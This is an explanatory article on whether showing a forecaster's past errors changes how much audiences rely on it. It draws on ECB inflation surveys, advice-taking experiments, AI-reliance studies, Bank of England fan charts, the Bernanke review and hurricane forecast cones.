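# Does showing a forecaster's past errors change how much audiences rely on it?

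## How much a record of past errors should change reliance

A forecaster's error record shows how far its earlier forecasts missed, as a list, a chart or a single summary figure. Audiences of central banks and weather services cannot check a forecast on the day they hear it, so some forecasters publish a record beside the new forecast to help people judge it. The usual hope is that people will then rely more on accurate forecasters and less on inaccurate ones. But people might also trust a forecaster less because it admits errors, or more because it is open about them, regardless of how large the errors are. Economists have studied this with survey experiments on inflation forecasts, psychologists with experiments on advice, and computer scientists with experiments in which an AI system helps people decide. Judging their results requires a standard for how much a sensible reader should change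 their reliance on a forecaster after seeing its record.

In September 2022, the European Central Bank (ECB) projected that euro-area inflation, which had been 9.1% in August, would fall to 2.3% by the end of 2024. Bulutay (2024), in *Better than Perceived?*, showed this projection to German households in a regular survey run by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. One randomly chosen group read only the projection. Two other groups also read, in a one-sentence error record, that the ECB's inflation projections had missed by less than one percentage point on average between 2001 and 2021.

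Whether the record of past errors should pull a household closer to 2.3% depends on what the household already believed about the ECB. Bulutay asked one group to guess the average miss before revealing it. Only 13.5% chose the correct range of zero to one point, although 77 of the 94 past projections had landed within a point of the outcome. At least 21% thought the average miss was bigger than 2.3 points, the largest single miss in the period. For most of these households, then, the record showed that the ECB was more accurate than they had thought. The same information would have made the ECB look less accurate to a public that thought it nearly infallible.

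### Errors, bias and calibration

In the table below, a forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a negative error means that the forecast was too low. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction, and the average of the signed errors measures it. The figures in the table are invented.

| Year | Actual inflation | Forecaster A | A's error | Forecaster B | B's error |
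|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 0.6 | | 0.6 |
| Average error (bias) | | | 0.0 | | −0.6 |

The full list of errors gives readers a reason to treat A and B differently, which the mean absolute errors alone do not. B has been too low every year, so a reader can add 0.6 to B's next forecast and probably do better than B. Applying that correction to all five years would have given B a mean absolute error of 0.16, though this figure is flattering because it uses hindsight. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts that the economists Bates and Granger, who in 1969 worked out how to combine two forecasts, told forecasters to check for bias and correct it before deciding on any weights.

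Bias also matters because the public often suspects it. In a second survey, in September 2023, Bulutay found that 62% of respondents expected the ECB's inflation forecast to be below actual inflation, while 19% expected the opposite and 19% expected it to be exactly right. A mean absolute error cannot show whether that suspicion is correct, because it leaves out whether each forecast was too high or too low.

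An unbiased forecaster may still be of little use. Conrad, Enders and Müller found in *Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited* that the ECB's inflation forecasts were unbiased but contained little information more than three quarters ahead. Bulutay's households read a projection for more than two years ahead, and the sentence about past misses did not distinguish short horizons from long ones. Ideally, a reader would have the record for forecasts at the same horizon.

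Probability forecasts need a different measure, because a single outcome can't show whether a stated chance of 70% was right. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance on twenty occasions is well calibrated at that level if the event happens on fourteen of them, and overconfident if it happens on only ten. Calibration has the same weakness as lack of bias, because a forecaster can achieve it without being informative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be wet.

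### Measuring reliance

Reliance is how far a person's judgement or action follows the forecast. When the forecast is a number, researchers usually ask for an estimate, show the forecast, and ask again. The weight on the forecast is then the share of the gap that the person closes:

weight = (updated estimate − first estimate) ÷ (forecast − first estimate)

Psychologists measure how much people rely on advice by the "weight of advice", the fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the advice that they close when they revise. A household that first expects 5.3% inflation, reads a forecast of 2.3% and revises to 3.8% has moved 1.5 of a possible 3.0 percentage points, a weight of 0.5. The weight is zero if the household ignores the forecast and one if it adopts the forecast outright. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*,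 pooled 129 datasets that use this measure, with 17,296 participants, and note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice.

According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the ratio becomes unstable when the advice lies close to the first estimate, and it can fall below zero or above one. Someone who first says 2.4%, reads 2.3% and then settles on 2.6% gets a weight of −2, which does not meaningfully describe what they did. The mean weight can also mislead. If half a sample ignores the forecast and the other half adopts it, the mean is 0.5 even though nobody compromised. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* attributes this point to the psychologists Soll and Larrick. The problem is a concern with inflation forecasts. In an experiment by Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich, reported in *Inflation expectations and cognitive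 uncertainty*, 328 of 1,036 participants did not change their estimate.

To avoid the unstable ratios, economists often estimate one weight for a whole group. They plot each person's revision against the gap between the forecast and that person's first estimate, and the slope of the fitted line is the group's weight. Bulutay also had a comparison group read an irrelevant figure, Germany's population growth of 2%, because people may shift their estimates towards any small number they have just seen.

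Much advice is yes or no, such as whether a loan applicant will default or whether a scan shows a tumour. A person can't move partway towards such advice, so reliance is measured as a frequency. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. The condition matters because when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or already thought the same.

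Overreliance means following a forecast more than its accuracy warrants, or accepting advice that is wrong. Underreliance means following it less than its accuracy warrants, or rejecting advice that is right. Each definition combines two ideas that can conflict. Suppose a person and an AI adviser disagree on a hundred yes-or-no questions, and the adviser is right on seventy. If the person can't tell which thirty recommendations are wrong, the best policy is to follow all hundred. Someone who does this overrelies in thirty cases when each is judged separately, even though they rely on the adviser exactly as much as they should given what they know.

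Guo and colleagues take the second view, and compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They split the loss from bad decisions into a part caused by relying too much or too little overall and a part caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. An error record mainly affects the overall level of reliance. Guo and colleagues suggest that people with mistaken beliefs about an AI's accuracy might benefit from seeing its accuracy on test cases, which is what a record shows. But a single average doesn't help people tell which forecasts will be wrong. For that, the publisher would have to break the record down by the conditions in which errors occurred. So a record could stop people from relying too much on a forecaster overall without making them better at spotting a wrong forecast.

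Reported trust is something else again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and separate trust, an attitude that people report on a questionnaire, from reliance, which researchers can observe. People may give a high trust rating to a system that happens to agree with them, or depend on one they distrust because they have no alternative. An audience might well think better of a forecaster for publishing its mistakes and at the same time put less weight on its next forecast. A study that only asked about trust would miss half of that. (Readers who look up the weight-of-advice formula in Raees and Papangelis should know that their appendix prints it upside down.)

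### The benchmark weight

To work out how much weight a forecast should get, suppose that the reader's first estimate and the forecast each equal the true figure plus an error. The two errors average zero, are independent of each other, and follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The error variance is the average squared error, written R for the reader and F for the forecaster. Its square root is the standard error. A forecaster with a standard error of 0.5 points is within half a point of the truth about two times in three.

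A reader who puts weight w on the forecast ends up with an estimate whose error variance is

(1 − w)²R + w²F

There is no third term because the errors are independent. Raising w shrinks the part of the error that comes from the reader and swells the part that comes from the forecaster. The slope of the sum is −2(1 − w)R + 2wF, and it reaches zero, at the lowest possible variance, when

w = R ÷ (R + F)

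The benchmark weight is the reader's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. Beckmann and colleagues treat it as the weight a rational reader would use, and McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, use the same ratio to define the ideal response to a central bank. It is the oldest result in the literature on combining forecasts, which *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews. The formula gives the best fixed weight even if the errors are not normal, and if they are normal, no other rule does better.

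If a reader's own standard error is 1.5 points, R is 2.25. For a forecaster with a standard error of 0.5, F is 0.25 and the benchmark weight is 2.25 ÷ 2.50, or 0.90. For a forecaster whose standard error is 1.5, the same as the reader's, the weight is 0.50. That forecast is still useful, because averaging two independent guesses of equal quality lowers the standard error from 1.5 to about 1.1.

Suppose the reader has no record and must guess how accurate the forecaster is. If she wrongly assumes a standard error of 2.0 for the accurate forecaster, she gives the forecast a weight of 2.25 ÷ 6.25, or 0.36, and seeing the record should raise that weight to 0.90. If she instead assumes 0.5 for the forecaster whose true standard error is 1.5, she gives a weight of 0.90, and the record should lower it to 0.50. Whether an error record should raise or lower reliance therefore depends on how accurate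 the reader believed the forecaster was before seeing it.

In this example, underreliance does more damage than overreliance, although public discussion tends to focus on overreliance. The reader who puts a weight of 0.36 on the accurate forecaster ends up with a standard error of 0.98, when she could have had 0.47. The reader who puts 0.90 on the poor forecaster ends up with 1.36 instead of 1.06. The order could reverse with other numbers, which is a reason to measure lost accuracy as well as misplaced weight.

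*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also uses the formula in reverse, to infer from the weight a person gives advice how precise they take the adviser to be. The adviser's implied precision relative to the person's own is w ÷ (1 − w), where precision is one divided by the variance. People in advice experiments typically give advice a weight of about 0.30, as if the adviser's error variance were 2.3 times their own. That may be a considered judgement in some cases, but across hundreds of experiments, many of them with advisers no worse than the participants, it looks more like a habit of preferring one's own opinion.

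Published records rarely give standard errors, but if the errors are normal and unbiased, the standard error is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. Bulutay's households read that the ECB's average miss was at most one point, which corresponds to a standard error of at most 1.25. A household whose own standard error is 1.5 should therefore give the ECB a weight of at least 0.59. If the same household had believed the average miss was three points, it would have given a weight of 0.14. On these assumptions, reading one short sentence about the ECB's record should roughly quadruple the household's reliance on it.

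A count of past misses can also be converted into a benchmark weight. In June 2020, Beckmann and colleagues showed US residents real forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Some participants read a forecast of 2.90% inflation from a professional who had missed by more than one percentage point in two of the last ten annual forecasts. Others read a forecast of 2.90% from a professional who had missed by that much in six of ten. Participants expected their own predictions to miss by that much about 4.9 times in ten. If errors are normally distributed, these rates imply standard errors of about 0.8 points for the first professional, 1.9 for the second and 1.45 for the participants. The benchmark weights are then 0.78 for the better record and 0.37 for the worse, so identical forecasts should move people by very different amounts.

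The assumption of independent errors is the most doubtful. Readers and forecasters watch the same news, and both failed to foresee many of the same shocks. Suppose the errors of the reader with a standard error of 1.5 and the forecaster with 0.5 have a correlation of one third. The best weight on the forecaster then rises from 0.90 to 1.00, because the reader knows nothing that the forecaster doesn't. In principle, a reader who shares a better forecaster's sources should therefore defer even more. But correlations are hard to estimate, and the studies reviewed in *Forecast combinations* found that people who combine forecasts generally do better when they ignore the correlations.

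Beckmann and colleagues add a term to the benchmark for the mental effort of understanding a forecast. Like error, effort increases the denominator and so lowers the weight. They were writing about the display of the forecast itself, but the same logic could apply to a record of past errors. A cluttered chart of those errors might reduce reliance even on an excellent forecaster because it is hard to read.

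### Short records, changed conditions and chosen windows

The benchmark assumes that the forecaster's standard error is known. In practice, it has to be estimated from past errors, and a short record gives a poor estimate. For n independent normal errors, the relative uncertainty of the estimated standard deviation is roughly 1 ÷ √(2n). *Detection of ultra-high-energy cosmic rays in the southern hemisphere with FAST* (2025), a physics paper, derives this textbook result in an appendix. With twelve errors, or three years of quarterly forecasts, the uncertainty is about 20%. Reducing it to 10% requires fifty errors, or more than twelve years of quarterly forecasts.

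How much this matters depends on the forecaster. For the reader with a standard error of 1.5, 20% uncertainty around a forecaster's standard error of 0.5 moves the benchmark weight only between 0.86 and 0.93. The same uncertainty around a standard error of 1.5 moves it between 0.41 and 0.61. Counts of misses are even less precise. At the usual 95% level, two misses in ten are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that a cautious statistician would hesitate to say that one of Beckmann's two professionals is better than the other.

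A careful reader therefore combines a short record with her prior belief. *Forecast combinations* describes several formal ways to do so. In one, from Clemen and Winkler in 1986, the prior belief counts as a certain number of past observations, and the record gradually outweighs it as errors accumulate. Someone with a firm and reasonable opinion of a forecaster should move only part of the way from 0.36 to 0.90 after seeing twelve errors. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because participants who react less to a record than the simple benchmark implies may be stubborn, or they may have noticed that ten or twelve observations are not many.

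A record of past errors can also become less informative when conditions change. Bates and Granger's weights are optimal only while error variances stay stable. The ECB record covered 2001 to 2021, when inflation was mostly low and steady, but households read it in September 2022, when inflation was 9.1% and still rising. The sentence about past misses was true, but it probably told them little about a forecast made during an inflation surge.

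When conditions change, it makes sense to give recent errors more weight, up to a point. Forecasters who combine other people's forecasts often compute weights from a rolling window of recent errors, or discount old ones. *Forecast combinations* notes that weights from a very short window become erratic, and that discounting old errors works poorly when nothing has changed. Recency bias means giving the latest errors more weight than the whole record warrants. Someone who relies on the last four quarters after a real upheaval is not showing this bias, but an outside observer will often find it hard to tell whether the extra weight is justified.

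Finally, whoever publishes a record chooses where it starts and stops. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard error of 0.75 over twenty years, followed by one year with a miss of six points. If the record ends before the bad year, the reader with a standard error of 1.5 should give the forecaster a weight of 0.80. If it includes that year, the forecaster's standard error doubles to 1.5 and the weight falls to 0.50. The mean absolute error rises only from about 0.60 to 0.86, because it does not square the large miss. A publisher can therefore make a record look better without saying anything false, by choosing the period or the summary figure. This can happen without bad intent. A record that ran to the end of 2021 was reasonable to show in 2022, but it left out the months that mattered most.

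Selection bias can also come from which forecasters are included. Beckmann and colleagues needed a record to show, so they drew their professionals from those who had forecast without a break for ten years. That would exclude forecasters who gave up after a run of bad misses, as would any league table of forecasters still in business.

### A record against none, and a good record against a bad one

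Experiments on showing people a forecaster's errors take two forms. In one, which Bulutay's survey includes, some people see a forecast with its record and others see the forecast alone. In the other, everyone sees a record and the researchers vary how good it is. In Beckmann and colleagues' experiment, for example, all 1,036 participants learned how often their professional had missed. Only the first kind can show what happens when a forecaster starts to publish a record.

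The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to a conclusion such as "past accuracy affects reliance". The next table shows how much they can differ. It applies the benchmark to the reader with a standard error of 1.5, first with no record, under three assumptions about the forecaster, and then with a good record (a standard error of 0.5) or a bad one (1.5).

| Forecaster's standard error, as the reader assumes it | Weight with no record | Change after a good record | Change after a bad record | Gap between good and bad |
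|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | +0.21 | −0.19 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 0.36 | +0.54 | +0.14 | 0.40 |

The gap in reliance between good and bad records is 0.40 in every row, but the effect of publishing a record depends on how much readers trusted the forecaster beforehand. Among readers who start out trustful, a record either lowers reliance or leaves it unchanged. Among sceptics, even a bad record raises reliance, because the forecaster turns out to be less inaccurate than they thought. An experiment that compared only good records with bad ones would therefore find the same gap in all three populations and could not distinguish between them.

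Work on advice points the same way. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 48% of the way towards advisers whom researchers had described as high quality, 32% towards those described as low quality, and 37% when the description was neutral. The gap between high and low is 16 percentage points, but compared with the neutral case, a favourable description adds 11 and an unfavourable one subtracts 5. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of showing past errors, because the descriptions were mostly labels such as "expert" and "novice", and people can still infer something from a neutral label. Experiments on AI often give participants a stated accuracy, which calls for similar caution, since comparing 90% with 60% doesn't show how either figure changes reliance relative to giving none.

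There is a respectable case for comparing people shown a good record with people shown a bad one. *Steering clear of experimental economics hazards*, a blog post on experimental method, argues that comparing informed with uninformed people is usually a mistake, because the direction of the effect depends on participants' prior beliefs, which the experimenter does not control. Telling one group that a quantity is high and another that it is low removes this problem. This seems right for a researcher who wants to know whether beliefs about accuracy drive reliance. But a forecaster deciding whether to publish a record faces a different question, because it has to account for the mix of prior beliefs in its audience.

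It is probably better to keep the group without a record and also measure prior beliefs. Bulutay did this in part, by asking one group to guess the ECB's average miss before revealing it and giving another group the same information without asking for a guess. Comparing the two groups also shows whether guessing itself changes how people respond. Without a measure of prior beliefs, an average can hide large changes in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster's true standard error is 1.0, but half the audience assumes it is 2.0 and the other half assumes 0.5. An accurate record should raise the weight the first half gives the forecast from 0.36 to 0.69 and lower the weight the second half gives it from 0.90 to 0.69. The average weight rises by only 0.06, so an experimenter who looked only at the average might conclude that the record hardly mattered, even though every reader now gives the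 forecast the right weight.

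## Published charts of past error and how readers understand them

Forecasters who publish something about their past errors often turn them into a band around the new forecast. The Bank of England draws a fan and the US National Hurricane Center draws a cone, and larger past errors make both wider. Readers can see from the band how uncertain the new forecast is supposed to be, but they can't see any old forecast, how bad the worst miss was, or whether the misses ran in one direction. An experiment that adds a band to a forecast therefore tests something different from one that adds a record of past errors, and the results of one need not hold for the other.

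### How past misses set the width of a fan chart

A fan chart surrounds a forecast with widening bands of probability. The Bank of England introduced fan charts in the 1990s and draws them for inflation, GDP growth and unemployment. Staff collect the errors of earlier forecasts for each variable, separately by horizon, because forecasts for three years ahead usually miss by more than forecasts for the next quarter. They match the width of the bands at each horizon to the spread of those errors and draw the bands around the new central projection. According to a note in the February edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the errors run from 2004 to the second quarter of 2025, excluding those made during the pandemic. The outcome should fall in the darkest band 30 times in 100, in the lighter bands 60 times, and outside the fan 10 times.

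If the forecast is 2% inflation and past errors at that horizon were normally distributed with a standard error of one percentage point, the darkest band runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%. The next pair of bands extends to 1.2% and 2.8%, and the edges of the fan lie at 0.4% and 3.6%. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the edges would lie at about −0.5% and 4.5%. A reader who knew how the bands are calculated could use the width of the fan to work out the typical size of past errors.

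For a long time that calculation would have failed, because the fan combined past errors with the committee's judgement and outsiders could not separate the two. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, widened the fan when it thought the outlook unusually uncertain and narrowed it when it thought the outlook unusually clear. The committee also tilted the fan upwards or downwards to show which risks worried it more. By February 2026 it had stopped using the tilt in this way, and according to the chart's note, the width reflected past errors alone. The recent fans are therefore closer to an error record than the ones Bernanke examined.

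The width of the fan still depends on which past errors the Bank includes. In 2024 the Bank gave the errors of 2020 a reduced weight, and by 2026 it was leaving out pandemic errors altogether. This is defensible, because one extraordinary year could widen the fan for decades. But the resulting fan shows the forecast's uncertainty only if nothing like the pandemic happens again, and most readers will probably not reach the note where the Bank states this.

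*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, a set of slides by Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), compares the Bank's fan charts with what happened. The inflation charts were relatively well calibrated and the GDP charts less so. A statistical method did better than the fan charts in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

The Federal Reserve has long given similar information as numbers. Alongside its policymakers' quarterly projections, it has printed a table of average historical projection errors, with a plus-or-minus figure for each variable and each year ahead. The figure is the root mean squared error, which for unbiased forecasts equals the standard error. The errors come from a range of private and government forecasters over about twenty years, not from the policymakers themselves. The table is therefore a guide to how hard the American economy is to forecast, but readers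 can't use it to judge how well the policymakers forecast it.

### The hurricane cone

The National Hurricane Center (NHC)'s cone shows the probable path of a storm's centre over the next five days. The NHC predicts the centre's position at set times, such as 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead. For each of those times, it finds the radius that would have contained two-thirds of its official forecast errors over the previous five years, and draws a circle of that radius around the new predicted position. The cone is the area these circles sweep out along the track. The NHC published these radii for 2026, based on errors from 2021 to 2025. They are in nautical miles (one is about 1.85 kilometres), and the 2025 column is calculated from the changes the NHC listed.

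| Hours ahead | Atlantic, 2025 | Atlantic, 2026 | Eastern and central North Pacific, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 | 39 | 37 |
| 48 | 67 | 62 | 56 |
| 72 | 100 | 95 | 78 |
| 96 | 142 | 134 | 106 |
| 120 | 213 | 200 | 138 |

The Atlantic cone shrank at most horizons because the five-year record improved. Viewers are unlikely to notice, since they don't see last year's cone next to this year's. The radii also stay the same all season, so two Atlantic storms get the same circles even if forecasters are confident about one and very unsure where the other will turn. The cone is therefore based more purely on past errors than the Bank's older fans were, so it contains little information about the storm on the screen.

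When the cone first appeared in 2002, the Center used the average miss over the previous ten years as the radius of its circles. It switched to the two-thirds rule in 2007. If misses scatter evenly in all directions and follow a normal distribution, a circle with the average miss as its radius contains about 54% of outcomes. Two cones from different years could therefore look similar even though their circles contain different shares of outcomes.

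The Center tested another rule in 2026, alongside the operational cone. The current method treats all misses of the same distance alike. A storm that follows the predicted path but runs half a day late may count as the same size of miss as one that veers towards another stretch of coast. The experimental cone uses ellipses, which allow for errors of speed and errors of direction separately. As the National Hurricane Center explains, the axes come from the 90th percentile of each kind of error, and the centre should stay within each ellipse 90% of the time. (With independent normal errors, an ellipse whose axes were simply the two 90th percentiles would contain only about 74% of outcomes, so the Center presumably lengthens the axes to reach 90%.)

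People can misread the cone in several ways. According to PreventionWeb, maps before 2002 showed only a line for the forecast track, and experts had to urge the public not to focus on the "skinny line". The cone makes it easier to look beyond the line, but people can mistake its edge for the boundary of the danger. The cone covers only the path of the storm's centre. Wind, rain and flooding can reach well beyond it, and even the centre should fall outside its circle one time in three. Because the cone widens with time, someone might also think the storm is growing. The 2026 operational cone adds watches and warnings for inland areas of the United States, which the Center expects to help communicate wind risk, citing recommendations from social science research. This addresses confusion about where the danger lies but does not explain that the cone's width comes from the forecasters' own past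 errors.

### The Bernanke review's case against the fan chart

The Hurricane Center has been refining its band, but in April 2024 Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England eliminate its fan charts. He accepted that past errors are a defensible starting point for the width of the fans, but pointed out that they don't account for changes in how the Bank forecasts, in the structure of the economy or in the kinds of shocks that hit it. He was more critical of the committee's adjustments, which he thought had little or no basis in data and so gave a false sense of precision. The committee also did not systematically work out how a wider fan for inflation should affect the fans for growth and unemployment, so the fans were not consistent with one another.

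Bernanke also doubted that the public learned anything from the charts. His team conducted about 60 interviews, and most interviewees from the media and financial markets thought the fan charts had little value for communication. News reports rarely showed them. The notes under the charts at the time explained how to read the bands but gave no detail on how the Bank built them, so even a careful reader would not have learned from the chart that the Bank started from its past errors when setting the width.

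Bernanke proposed replacing the fan charts with a regular section on uncertainty. It could include the Bank's record of forecasting errors, perhaps with charts of errors over time, an analysis of recent misses, and any steps the Bank had taken to correct their causes. He thought this would be more rigorous and easier to understand. The claim about rigour is convincing, because a plot of actual errors contains no hidden judgement. The claim about understanding is more of a hunch, because it rests on interviews about the fan chart and not on a test of whether readers understand a record of errors better.

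According to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, the Bank of England said on the day the review was published that it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations and phase in the key reforms. Progress on this recommendation has been partial. In January 2026 the Bank published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, and in February it printed a box on the report's lessons in the same volume as its new forecast. That volume still contained fan charts, almost two years after Bernanke recommended dropping them.

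Reuters (2026) reported that in April the Bank replaced its central projection with three scenarios because of uncertainty caused by the war in Iran. By July the central projection was back, accompanied by two scenarios. Scenarios also communicate uncertainty, and Bernanke had recommended more of them, but they do not depend on past errors the way a fan chart does, so three possible paths for oil prices do not show readers how well the Bank has forecast before.

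Bernanke compared the Bank with six other central banks and found that most of them did not produce fan charts. The European Central Bank did, using symmetric fans based on its past projection errors. The central banks of Sweden, Canada and New Zealand published none, although all of the banks discussed uncertainty in words.

### Vintage charts and the direction of errors

A vintage chart plots successive past forecasts against what happened. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) includes a small one comparing actual inflation with the Bank's February and April projections. In February, staff projected that inflation would fall to 2.0% in June. In April, after the war had pushed up fuel prices, they expected 3.0%. The outcome was 2.6%, so the February forecast was 0.6 percentage points too low and the April forecast 0.4 too high. Readers can see both misses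 and that the Bank overshot when it corrected the first.

Two old forecasts are far too few to reveal a bias, but a longer series can reveal one that a symmetric band conceals. The invented forecasters A and B from the earlier table both had a root mean squared error of about 0.63 points, so a publisher who based a symmetric band on that figure would draw the same band for both. On a vintage chart, A's forecasts would fall on both sides of actual inflation, while B's would lie below it every year. B's band would also be off-centre and wider than necessary. After a 0.6-point correction for the bias, B's remaining errors have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so a correctly centred band could be about a third as wide.

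The Bank of England's real forecasts show something like B's pattern. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found that it had overpredicted unemployment since 2015. Its wage forecasts showed signs of bias before and after the pandemic, and after 2022 its medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low. A symmetric fan around the unemployment forecast could have contained most of the outcomes without showing that they kept landing in its lower half. Bernanke regarded a run of misses in one direction as a particularly strong signal that forecasters should rethink their model of the economy. For the public, such a run could also help confirm or dispel the suspicion, common among Bulutay's German respondents, that central banks forecast inflation too low.

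People can read too much into a run of misses in the same direction. Suppose a central bank publishes a three-year forecast every quarter, and then a war doubles the price of gas. Every forecast made before the war will miss in the same direction for every quarter after it. On a vintage chart, which plots each forecast as its own line, this could look like a dozen separate failures, but the errors are not independent because a single surprise caused them all.

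Another complication is that the Bank's forecasts are conditional. They assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect and that the government will keep to its announced tax and spending plans, even when the committee believes otherwise. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government would do nothing about household energy bills, although most people expected it to act. A vintage chart would show the resulting miss like any other. In his speech *Central reservations*, committee member Alan Taylor says the central forecast is always a "what-if" exercise and will justifiably differ from reality if its assumptions do not come to pass.

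In its evaluation, the Bank tries to separate these causes for its largest miss. Inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecast. The Bank reran the forecast as if staff had known later energy prices, and attributed about half of the error to energy and most of the rest to other global factors. This breakdown is useful, and a chart alone can't provide it, but the Bank made the error and has an obvious interest in finding that the causes lay abroad. It does concede in the same evaluation that these shocks cannot fully explain why inflation then stayed high for so long.

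Anyone drawing a vintage chart has to choose which figures to plot as the outcome, because statistical offices revise their data. The Bank's forecasts for GDP growth and the labour market look more accurate against the first published figures than against later revisions. The later figures are probably closer to the truth, but forecasters were working with the earlier ones.

Finally, a chart of one forecaster's misses doesn't show whether other forecasters did better. Bernanke found that one-year-ahead inflation forecasts at the Bank and its six peers mostly missed by less than two percentage points before 2020, and that errors at all seven then peaked above four points. The Bank was generally in the middle of the group. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, also concluded that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the large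 recent errors. In its own evaluation, the Bank compared its forecasts with three kinds of statistical or economic model and with a survey of outside forecasters, and none would have outperformed it over the past decade. Someone who saw only the Bank's misses might sensibly rely on it less and then turn to another forecaster who had done no better.

Weather and climate forecasters have tried publishing fuller records. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI), which has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997, published its results online as interactive maps and charts. IRI's *The Truth About Verification* explains that users can select the season and how far ahead the forecast was made, and see where it has done well. This comes closer to what is needed according to Guo and colleagues' analysis, because users can learn when to rely on the forecaster and when not to.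 But the pages are complex, and IRI aimed them mainly at national weather services, which would then produce something simpler for their own audiences.

### What readers make of the bands

Experiments on forecast bands give some reason to doubt that readers understand what a band's width means. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with 1,299 participants in the United States, using real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. In the third, everyone saw the same chart with the same band. The researchers randomly assigned people to captions that described the band as a 99%, 95%, 50% or 25% confidence interval, and half the groups also saw the percentage on the chart. Each person then rated the forecast's trustworthiness from 0 to 100.

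Participants' trust stayed high even when the caption said the band had only a 50% or 25% chance of containing the outcome, and they did not scale their trust in proportion to the stated figure. The caption should have made a large difference. For a band of the same width, with normal errors, the standard error must be about six times as large if the stated chance is 25% as it is if the chance is 95%. By the benchmark in the previous section, a reader who would give the forecast labelled 95% a weight of 0.50 should give the one labelled 25% less than 0.03.

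The experiment measured reported trust, so people might still have relied less on the 25% forecast if they had had to act on it. They may also have been rating the chart's honesty or the scientists' reputation. Still, the finding suggests that readers respond more to how a band looks than to its stated probability. If that holds for hurricanes, viewers of the experimental cone may notice the different shape but not that the probability has changed from two in three to nine in ten.

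The first two experiments compared a 95% band with charts showing up to fifteen forecasts as separate lines. Trust rose as the researchers added lines and levelled off at six to nine, but people trusted the simple displays most, including the band and a single line. They were also most likely to predict wrongly whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks when they saw the band. A band may therefore encourage overreliance by hiding disagreement between forecasters that would have made people hesitate.

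This band came from a combination of the ten forecasts that had performed best over the previous twelve weeks. That is a sensible use of an error record, but participants who saw the band could not tell from its shape how those forecasters were chosen.

Some displays that show more uncertainty reduce reliance on a forecast. Padilla and colleagues describe an experiment by Leffrang and colleagues in which people estimated COVID-19 hospitalisations before and after seeing a forecast. Those who saw many possible paths on one chart were less willing to move their estimates towards the forecast than those who saw a single line or a 95% band. We can't tell from the shift in estimates alone whether this was an improvement, because that depends on how much reliance the forecast deserved.

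### A laboratory comparison of forecasts with and without a band

Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, tested how an uncertainty band affects people who are paid to forecast accurately. Participants predicted inflation one and two periods ahead in a simulated economy, in two runs of 30 periods each. Their predictions affected the economy, as expectations are thought to do in real life. Inflation in each period was roughly 1.54 times the prediction for the next period, minus 0.58 times the prediction for the period after that, plus a small effect from a random shock to demand.

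In half of the sessions, seven people shared an economy and their median prediction drove inflation, while in the rest each person had their own economy. A computerised central bank published either nothing, a projection for the next five periods, or the same kind of projection with a band of one standard deviation on either side. The researchers ran six sessions of each combination, 36 in all. They counted a prediction as using the projection if it was within 0.05 percentage points of it.

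| Predictions that matched the projection | Projection alone | Projection with a band |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, one period ahead | 41% | 34% |
| Groups, two periods ahead | 31% | 23% |
| Individuals, one period ahead | 38% | 25% |
| Individuals, two periods ahead | 26% | 17% |

Use of the projection fell in all four comparisons, and the differences were statistically significant. The raw percentages probably understate the effect, because some predictions would have been that close to the projection by chance. Without any projection, 15% of predictions in groups and 11% of predictions by individuals were within 0.05 points of the figure the bank would have published. With these matches crudely subtracted from the one-period figures, the band reduced the projection's influence by about a quarter in groups and about half among individuals.

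However, the measure is strict. A person who moved 80% of the way towards the forecast would count as not using it, just like someone who ignored it. So the figures show how many people adopted the forecast outright, and they can't be converted into the average weight people gave it.

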